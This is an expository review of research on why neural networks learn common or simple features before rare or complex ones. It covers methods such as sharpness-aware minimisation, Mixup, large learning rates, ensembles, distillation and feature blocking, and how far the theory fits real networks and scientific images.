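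| Training set | Examples with the rare feature | Value of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 40 labels, 30 chosen at random | 8 | 0.3 |
| 40 labels, 30 chosen by the network | 32 | 1.3 |
| 200 labels | 40 | 1.6 |

For the common feature, even 8 examples would give a value of 26. In the simulation, both selection rules gave nearly the same accuracy as training on 200 labelled examples, while random selection still gave poor accuracy, as expected from the table.

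Nobody has to mark the hard examples beforehand, but the pool must contain enough of them. If every unlabelled cat picture showed ears, the network would classify them all with high confidence, and confidence would be no use for choosing among them. If the pool also contained close-ups, selecting the least confident predictions would pick them out, because the network gives a close-up only about a 51 per cent probability of being a cat. In real data, low confidence can also come from blur, glare or a picture that shows two animals. The theorem excludes such cases because it assumes that every example contains exactly one feature.

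### Calculating the gradient from a worse position

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the optimiser and keeps the data the same. At each step it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The usual aim is to find weights for which small changes hardly affect the loss. The extra gradient calculation roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

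In the 2024 analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, the temporary move also slows the fastest-growing feature. The network cubes its inner products, so a neuron's growth along a feature is proportional to the square of its overlap with that feature. Early in training, the loss depends mostly on the strong feature, so the move reduces the neuron's overlap with that feature most.

Take one neuron with an overlap of 0.1 with both features in the toy experiment described earlier, where growth along the strong feature is at first about 110 times faster. A move of length 0.02 reduces the first overlap to about 0.08 and hardly changes the second. Growth along the strong feature then falls by 36 per cent, and its advantage shrinks to about 70 times. (The example is not in the paper.)

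This is still a large advantage. The theorems show that with SAM, too, the network learns the strong feature first, and that its overlap with the weak one has barely changed by then. Another theorem shows that the gap between the two overlaps is smaller at every early step than with ordinary gradient descent. That alone would be weak evidence that SAM helps the network learn the weak feature, because the gap would also be smaller if SAM slowed all learning. In the paper's simulation, the strong feature did begin to grow quickly later with SAM, after about 450 steps instead of 250. But from about step 500, the weak feature contributed more with SAM than without it, which slower learning can't explain.

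SAM also slows memorisation. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that, early in training, SAM reduces the gradient along the noise vectors that the network is memorising. On CIFAR-10, SAM alone lowered the error of ResNet18 from 5.07 to 4.01 per cent, a larger reduction than any in the table of copies and synthetic images. Adding one synthetic version of each slow example lowered the error further, to 3.69 per cent.

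The mechanism would not carry over to the cat-and-dog network. An active ReLU neuron adds the same patch to its weights whatever its overlap, so the temporary move changes only the error factor, which ears and fur share in every easy picture. As long as the move doesn't switch any detectors off, fur should still grow at 1/k of the speed of ears. (This argument is not in the papers.)

### Letting a common feature carry a rare one

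Mixup trains the network on blends of two training examples. If λ is the weight of the first, the blended input and label are

$$\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j .$$

In Mixup, a blend of a cat and a dog might have the label "70 per cent cat, 30 per cent dog". Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023) show in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* how this can help a network learn rare features. Each example in their model has either the common feature of its class or, with a small probability ρ, a rare one. Some patches also contain weak copies of a common feature, which may belong to the wrong class. An example with a rare feature and weak copies of the wrong class's common feature is therefore much like a hard cat.

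A network trained in the ordinary way provably has a test error of at least ρ/2.01 throughout training. It fits the rare-feature training examples by memorising their noise, and the weak copies cause it to misclassify nearly half of new rare-feature examples. With Mixup, the test error is almost zero at some point during training.

Mixup helps because blending two examples can put both features in the same patch, as in λv + (1 − λ)v′, where v is the common feature and v′ the rare one. A neuron that already responds to v is active on this patch, so its update adds both v and v′ to its weights. Its overlap with v′ therefore grows along with its overlap with v, reaching about ρ times the size. Without Mixup, the overlap with v′ would have to grow from its tiny initial value, and the network would fit the noise first.

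The overlap is still small, but the weak copies in the model are even weaker. With 10,000 training examples and all constants set to 1, ρ is 0.001 and the weak copies have a strength of 0.0001. The network squares its inner products, so its response to the rare feature is about a millionth of its response to the common one, and its response to a weak copy is 100 times smaller still. A dog ear of strength 0.2, like the one in the hard Persian, would easily outweigh the rare feature. In the ReLU network of Hong and colleagues, moreover, ordinary training already gives fur an overlap proportional to its frequency. Mixup thus seems to remove the disadvantage that compounding growth creates, but not the one that comes from rarity itself. (The comparison and the figures are not in the papers.)

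The theorem describes the network at some step during training rather than at the end. Zou and colleagues conclude from the proof that most of Mixup's benefit arises early, and they tested switching it off partway through. Test error was similar to or lower than with Mixup throughout. They also trained ResNet18 and another image network on CIFAR-10 with a mixing weight of 0.7 for the pictures and 0.8 for the labels. This worked about as well as using the same weight for both, which counts against the common explanation that Mixup helps by teaching the network to behave linearly between examples.

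### Keeping the error from disappearing

A feature that the network learns quickly starves the others because it reduces the error to nearly zero. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, study training in which this doesn't happen because the steps are too large. The output keeps jumping past its target and back. (Flipping labels at random during training also keeps the error alive, by a different route.)

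Their examples all contain a weak feature v, and most also contain a strong feature u that is at least 100 times as long. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label, which is +1 or −1. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss penalises an output that is too large as well as one that is too small.

It may seem that the upward and downward steps should cancel, but a short calculation shows why they don't. (It simplifies the argument in the paper.) Let e be the amount by which the output falls short of the target, so that e is negative after an overshoot. Ignoring all patches except u, each step multiplies the neurons' overlaps with u by 1 + ce, where $c = 2\eta\|u\|^2/m$ and m is the number of neurons for each label. If the output alternates between two values, two successive steps have to cancel:

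$$(1+ce_1)(1+ce_2) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_1+e_2 = -c\,e_1e_2 .$$

The two errors have opposite signs, but their sum is positive, so the output falls short on average. The overlaps with v change by factors of the same form, but with a much smaller constant. The steps therefore nearly add up instead of cancelling, and the weak feature grows.

In the paper's simulation, u had length 2, v had length 0.4, m was 8 and the large learning rate was 1.2. With these values, the formula gives outputs that alternate between 0.53 and 1.30 times the target. The overlap with v grows by about 0.8 per cent every two steps and doubles in about 180 steps. With the small learning rate of 0.1, the output settles at the target and the overlap stops growing. The simulation showed the same contrast between the two learning rates.

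Lu and colleagues prove that the network learns the weak feature if the output on examples with the strong feature always stays at least a fixed distance from the target. They assume this oscillation instead of deriving it. By the calculation above, a lasting oscillation requires c above 1, but their theorem covers only learning rates for which c is at most 0.8. The simulation's learning rate of 1.2 is above the theorem's limit, which is also 0.8 for these settings. It isn't clear that the assumption can hold in the range the theorem covers, although noise patches might make the output less stable than the simplified calculation suggests.

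The weak feature is also present in every example, so the theorem is about faint features, not rare ones. With cross-entropy, the error factor never becomes negative, so an overshoot on an easy cat would not push its score back down. In a test on CIFAR-10, ResNet18 reached a higher test accuracy with a learning rate of 0.75 than with 0.01, and its training loss fluctuated much more. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that faint features were the reason for the higher accuracy.

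### Combining networks that learned different features

If different networks miss different features, one can average their outputs to form an ensemble. Allen-Zhu and Li designed their multi-view model to explain why ensembles work. In that model, chance largely determines which of a class's two features a network misses.

If each of ten independently trained networks has an even chance of learning a given feature, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If only a few have learned it, their confident answers outweigh the weak and inconsistent answers of the others. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that an ensemble of enough networks makes almost no errors.

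Running ten networks for every picture is slow, so practitioners often use distillation, which trains one new network to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities. Distillation works in the model because the probabilities contain more information than the labels. If a car's headlights look a little like cat's eyes, the ensemble may give "cat" a small probability, and the new network can match it only by learning about the headlights as well as the wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the new network then learns both features.

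Even a single network can serve as the teacher. The student learns the teacher's features as well as those it would have learned from its own initial weights, so it should miss a feature only if both networks would have missed it alone, which should happen about a quarter of the time. In experiments on CIFAR-100, single networks reached about 81.5 per cent accuracy, an ensemble of ten nearly 85 per cent, and a network distilled from the ensemble about 84 per cent. Training the ten networks jointly, as one large network, gave no comparable gain.

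Neither method needs a list of hard examples, but both depend on the networks having different weaknesses. In the cat-and-dog model, every network learns ears and has the same weak response to fur. Averaging ten such networks therefore leaves the response to fur weak, and a network distilled from them copies that weak response.

### A student that surpasses its teacher

A student can sometimes do better than a teacher that can't learn a feature. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this when the teacher is a linear convolutional network and the student is a two-layer ReLU network trained on the teacher's labels. Here a hard feature is one that a linear network can't use, such as a pattern that appears equally often as light on dark and dark on light. A linear network's responses to the two versions cancel, but a ReLU network can use a separate neuron for each. Such a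 feature may already be very common, and showing it more often would not help the teacher.

Suppose that 40 of 100 pictures contain only an easy feature, 40 contain both an easy and a hard feature, and 20 contain only the hard one. The teacher labels the 80 pictures with an easy feature correctly and guesses on the other 20, so about 10 labels are wrong. But the hard feature appears in 60 pictures, and about 50 of those have the right label. The student can therefore learn which class the hard feature belongs to, and then classify the 20 pictures that contain only that feature better than the teacher did.

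How well this works depends on the amount of data relative to the noise. When data is scarce, the student fits the wrong labels by memorising noise. It may still classify new examples well, depending on the number of training examples, as in the results on benign and harmful overfitting. When data is abundant, the student first learns the features and does not reproduce the teacher's mistakes. If training continues too long, the student can start to fit those mistakes, and its accuracy can fall.

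The result also relies on the teacher's errors being close to random. A network trained on easy cats and dogs makes systematic errors, because it classifies almost every close-up with a weak dog ear as a dog. If it labelled a student's training pictures, it would repeatedly label close-ups of Persian fur "dog". Those close-ups would also have the largest error factors once the student had learned ears, so the student could learn Persian fur as a feature of dogs.

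## How far the account fits real networks

The network in the theorem on coarse labels differs from ordinary image classifiers in six main ways. Its features are at right angles, each class has its own neurons, the second-layer weights never change, a hand-written rule sets the biases, every training step uses new pictures, and there are only two layers. Some of these assumptions matter little for the argument about ears and fur, but others could change its conclusion.

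### Features that overlap

The proof can treat each feature separately because the features are at right angles to one another. If Persian fur slightly resembled cat ears, a filter learning to detect fur would eventually respond to ears too. Ear patches would then contribute to its updates and, because they are k times as common as fur patches, would soon turn it into an ear detector.

The ear detectors would also respond to fur. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.03, positive or negative. With 100 breeds, a fur detector has grown only 0.01 times as much as an ear detector. A chance resemblance between fur and one class's ears could therefore affect the answer on a close-up more than anything the fur detectors have learned. (This argument is not in the paper.)

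*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) allows features to overlap. The signal is a + b or −a − b in one class and a − b or −a + b in the other, where a and b are perpendicular but can differ in length. If a is 1.5 times as long as b, signals from opposite classes can be 67 degrees apart instead of 90.

No linear classifier can do better than guessing on this data, but the two-layer network learns it. Whether memorised noise does harm depends on the same quantity that Kou and colleagues found for a single signal direction. But all four signals are equally common, so the result doesn't show how overlap would affect a rare feature.

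### Shared neurons and a trainable second layer

With two classes, giving each class its own neurons restricts the network less than it seems to. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the network is equivalent to one with a single output, in which cat neurons have a second-layer weight of +1 and dog neurons −1. Cao and colleagues write their network in this form. The fixed signs do restrict the network, because a dog neuron can never become a cat neuron.

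Sharing matters more with breed labels. In the theorem, each cat breed has to grow its own ear detectors, whereas an ordinary network could use one group for all of them. By the update rule, shared ear detectors would at first grow as fast as they do under class labels. The network would still need fur to tell the breeds apart, so this need not prevent it from learning fur. (These observations are not in the papers.)

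A trainable second layer could widen the gap between ears and fur, as calculated earlier, and it also changes when the hidden layer learns. In the analysis in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025), the output layer first learns from the responses of random hidden neurons, and the hidden layer receives a gradient with useful information about the labels only after that.

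### Thresholds and new pictures

Karp and colleagues showed that the hand-set bias rule isn't essential by using a learned threshold instead. Meng and colleagues use no bias, but each of their inputs contains only one noise patch, so noise has little chance to add up.

New pictures at every step require an enormous supply of data. With 100 breeds and d = 1,000, a batch must contain more than 100,000 pictures, even without the logarithmic factors. The 10,200 steps in the earlier example would then use about a billion different pictures, 80 times as many as ImageNet21k contains. (The estimate is not in the paper.)

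Reusing pictures would let the network memorise them, but the theorem's reason for failure would remain, because ears would still be far more common than any one kind of fur. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) studies a different model and assumes in its proofs that different layers train on separate batches. Its simulations gave similar results when the layers shared batches.

### More than two layers

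*The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) calls shallow networks limited idealisations of modern networks, for which depth is critical. In the simulations in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, for example, three-layer networks did better on tasks built up in stages than any shallow network could.

Depth could also change which feature has the advantage. The cat-and-dog model makes ears and fur equally easy to detect. In a photograph, fur is a texture, which a few early layers may be able to detect, while an ear is a shape that may need more. In the multilayer version of the 2025 grokking analysis, the lowest layer learns first, and each higher layer has to wait for useful input from below. A deep network might therefore learn some kinds of fur before ears, even if ears are more common. (This possibility is not a result in the papers.)

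More data can help a network use weak features. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) builds a network's features layer by layer with a spectral method. On CIFAR-10, the best number of features to keep rose or stayed the same as the training set grew, which fits the paper's prediction that weaker directions become usable with more data. In the theorem on coarse labels, by contrast, adding any realistic number of easy pictures does not make fur a substantial part of the score.

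### The sizes that the theorem requires

The conditions in Hong and colleagues' appendix look strange at ordinary sizes. For d = 1,000, log d is 6.91, and the typical length of a noise patch is

$$\frac{1}{\log^{10} d} \approx 4\times 10^{-9},$$

compared with 1 for a feature. The number of patches times the standard deviation of the noise must also exceed some power of log d. Even if it only had to exceed 1, the number of patches would have to satisfy

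$$P > \sqrt d\,\log^{10} d \approx 8\times10^{9}.$$

For very large d, this grows roughly like $\sqrt d$, which sounds harmless and would give 32 patches here. The logarithmic factor multiplies that by 250 million. A single input would contain as many numbers as about 50 million colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. (These figures set all constants to 1 and are not in the paper.)

These sizes are extreme so that every unwanted term vanishes in the limit, which keeps the proof simple. The mechanism doesn't require such extreme sizes, because ear detectors grow k times as fast as fur detectors at any size, as long as the detectors remain separate.

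Noise doesn't have to be tiny either. Suppose a trained detector had a threshold of 30 per cent of its growth, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction. A noise patch would then be about 1.6 times as long as a feature, but it would activate the detector only about once in a billion patches. (This example, too, is not in the paper.)

The theorem doesn't prove that this happens in a network of ordinary size. A term of order 1/log d vanishes as d grows, but at d = 1,000 it could be 0.14, while fur contributes only about 0.01 of the score when there are 100 breeds. Terms that are negligible for large enough d could therefore outweigh the effect described by the theorem. A network of ordinary size would also have too few neurons for the detector count to hold.

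Experiments are needed to show whether the mechanism holds outside these conditions. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) tests another simplified theory in this way. The theory predicts, among other things, that a property called abstraction increases with depth and decreases with the size of the initial weights. The researchers trained small ResNets on pictures of three-dimensional shapes, with 20 runs per setting. Both predictions held qualitatively, although the networks violated many of the theory's assumptions.

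### Features that have nothing to do with the label

In the cat-and-dog model, grass in a separate patch doesn't activate an ear detector, so the grass never enters the detector's weights. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies inputs without this separation. Each input is a single vector that mixes core features, which depend on the class, with background features, which are equally common in both classes.

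If a neuron raises the score of the first class, training makes it active on nearly all inputs from that class and almost none from the other. Its updates therefore add backgrounds from the first class but subtract hardly any from the second, so the backgrounds build up in its weights. A linear neuron has no such asymmetry, so the two contributions cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove both results and call the build-up feature contamination.

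Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that there are four core features and two background features, all equally strong, and the neuron has learned them equally. If the backgrounds change sign in the test data, its average response falls from six units to two. The theorem shows that the loss becomes small on the original kind of data but remains substantial after such a change. It uses the hinge loss, which also penalises correct answers with too small a lead, so a substantial loss doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers. In the example, the answers would still be right on average.

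Zhang and colleagues also trained student networks to reproduce the internal representations of pretrained networks such as CLIP. The students did about as well as their teachers on familiar kinds of pictures, but on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the teachers. Trained students also had more class-specific neurons than random networks, as the theory predicts. In another test, adding red borders unrelated to the label changed the colours in the features a ResNet learned.

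These experiments fit the theory, but students and teachers also differ in other ways, including their training data. Feature contamination also has a different cause from the failure on hard cats, because it can occur even when fur is common and simple. Even a well-trained fur detector could respond weakly to fur against an unusual background.

### Easy and hard pictures in different architectures

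Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, compared which pictures different networks learn early. They trained each network ten times and averaged each picture's loss at a given point in training. They classed the 10% of pictures with the lowest average loss as easy and the 10% with the highest as hard. They used three architectures on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet, from AlexNet to the much deeper DenseNet-121.

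Different architectures largely agreed on which ImageNet pictures were easy and hard, especially early in training. Easy pictures of the same class looked alike, while hard ones varied more. Kishida and Nakayama suggest that frequency explains which pictures are easy. For example, if most dogs in a dataset are white, the similar gradients from their pictures dominate the early updates, and black dogs become hard examples.

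This explanation resembles the one for ears and fur, but the experiment tests only the order of learning. The researchers never changed the number of white dogs, and pictures that look alike may also be simpler. Averaging over ten runs hides differences between individual networks, so the agreement doesn't rule out Allen-Zhu and Li's account, in which chance determines which features each network misses.

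Early hardness also predicted later hardness poorly. On CIFAR-10, only 17 to 28 per cent of the pictures that were hard at the start of training were among the hardest at the end, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. Memorisation may explain part of this.

Kishida and Nakayama also removed pictures from the training set. On CIFAR-10, removing mostly hard pictures reduced accuracy more than removing mostly easy ones. On ImageNet, they removed 30 per cent of the pictures, choosing mainly easy ones and recalculating which were easy as they went. Accuracy was about 1.1 percentage points higher than after removing the same number at random. So many easy pictures were redundant, as we would expect if they repeat the same common features.

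### Digits joined to photographs

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduces a dataset with two known features. Each picture joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class combines the digit 0 with cars, and the other combines the digit 1 with trucks, so either half of a picture is enough to identify its class. There are 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures.

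Shuffling one half among the test pictures showed which half a network used. Accuracy barely changed when the photographs were shuffled but fell to chance when the digits were. The networks ignored the photographs across different architectures and optimisers, and neither adversarial training nor combining networks into an ensemble prevented this.

Both halves appear in every picture, so the test varies the complexity of the features and not their frequency. In the cat-and-dog equations, two equally common and equally strong features would each supply half of the score. Here the network relied almost entirely on one half, so a feature can lose out even when it isn't rare.

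Saturation is at best a partial explanation for this, as another of the paper's experiments shows. Using synthetic data, Shah and colleagues made the simplest feature uninformative in 10 per cent of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95 per cent. The networks still relied on it, although more complex features could have classified every example. The misclassified examples should have kept large error factors, but these were evidently not enough to make the networks use the more complex features.

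Longer training doesn't seem to help either. In a similar experiment, *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that accuracy on altered pictures did not rise late in training. It is uncertain how far such results apply to ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use these composite pictures because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition.

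### Making a network use the photographs

*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposed an extra penalty during training to make networks use the photographs too, and tested it on a ten-class version of the dataset. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, instead blocks what earlier networks have learned. The method trains a four-layer network, finds the three input directions to which each weight matrix responds most strongly, and adds them to a list. It then trains a new network that can't use any direction on the list. If the columns of V are the listed directions, each gradient step for a weight matrix W becomes

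$$\nabla W \leftarrow \nabla W\,(I - VV^{\top}),$$

where I is the identity matrix. The method removes the same directions from the weights themselves, and the process repeats for many rounds.

Yunis tested the networks by swapping in a digit or photograph from the other class while keeping the label. In early rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, and swapping the photographs had no effect. In later rounds, swapping the photographs raised the error to 60 per cent or more. The error on unaltered test pictures also rose, because the method had destroyed much of the useful information from the digits.

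This, too, is a test of complexity. It supports the idea that the easier feature was blocking the harder one, since the same kind of network used the photographs once it could no longer rely on the digits. In the cat-and-dog network, blocking the ear direction would likewise have the same effect as removing ears from the training pictures. (The comparison is not in the thesis.)

In a further test, which gave weaker evidence, Yunis trained a linear classifier on the networks' middle layers to tell cars from trucks. It was 65.1 per cent accurate for networks from early rounds and 69.3 per cent for those from late rounds, with an uncertainty of 3.9 points on the second figure. Muon, an optimiser that gives weaker directions a relatively larger share of each update, didn't make the network use the photographs.

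The method did not work well in larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ResNet18 networks on small ImageNet pictures and tested their features on CIFAR-100. Blocking directions gave 30.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 29.8 per cent for networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Penalising similarity between the networks' internal representations gave 35.7 per cent, but the same penalty did not improve language models.

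### Complexity, order and frequency

Simple features can have an advantage before training begins. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a linear classifier could decode an easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. In the cat-and-dog model, ears and fur start out equal, so neither has this advantage.

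The same paper separated complexity from the order of learning by training networks on the harder feature first. This narrowed the gap between the two features, but the easy one still dominated the networks' internal representations, so the order of learning explains only part of its advantage.

*Representation biases* (2025) reports that the 2024 experiments also varied how often a feature occurred, which changed the order of learning and produced similar biases. This is more direct evidence about frequency, but it concerns how much of a representation each feature takes up, not how many errors the network makes when the common feature is missing.

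The coarse-label experiment by Yang and colleagues cannot settle that question either, because it merged unrelated classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs, which had no obvious common feature to compete with the rarer features.

### Infrared images of tissue

Oh and colleagues found a similar failure in scientific images. They imaged sections of prostate tissue in ten infrared bands, then stained the same sections and photographed them in colour. They trained ResNet50 networks to detect tumours from one kind of image or the other, using 15 splits of the data and keeping each patient's images together.

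| Input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Infrared translated into stained-looking images | 89.5% | 83.2% |

The infrared images contained enough information for much better results, because another network could translate them into images that worked almost as well as real stained tissue. The infrared classifiers made little use of shape and texture. When Oh and colleagues replaced each image with its average spectrum and retrained the networks, test accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The same change lowered the stained-tissue networks' accuracy by more than 20 points.

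The researchers attribute this to the spectrum being both easy to learn and informative. The spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6 per cent of the training images correctly, which left little pressure to learn spatial patterns. As examples became harder, the stained-tissue networks relied less on colour and more on texture, while the infrared networks still relied mainly on the spectrum.

The study mainly tests complexity. Its comparison of easy and hard examples also concerns the order of learning, but the researchers did not vary how often any feature appeared. Saturation again can't be the whole explanation, since the infrared networks still misclassified about 12 per cent of their training images. According to Oh and colleagues, training adjusted the networks to these images through small extensions of their existing spectral features, which worked poorly on new patients.

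Standard remedies helped only a little. Repeating the training examples that a first network got wrong raised test accuracy to 80.4 per cent, the best result among methods that used only the infrared images. Focal loss, which gives more weight to poorly fitted examples, reached 76.5 per cent. Combining the infrared images with their translated versions gave 84.7 per cent. The margins of error were 4 to 9 points, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.
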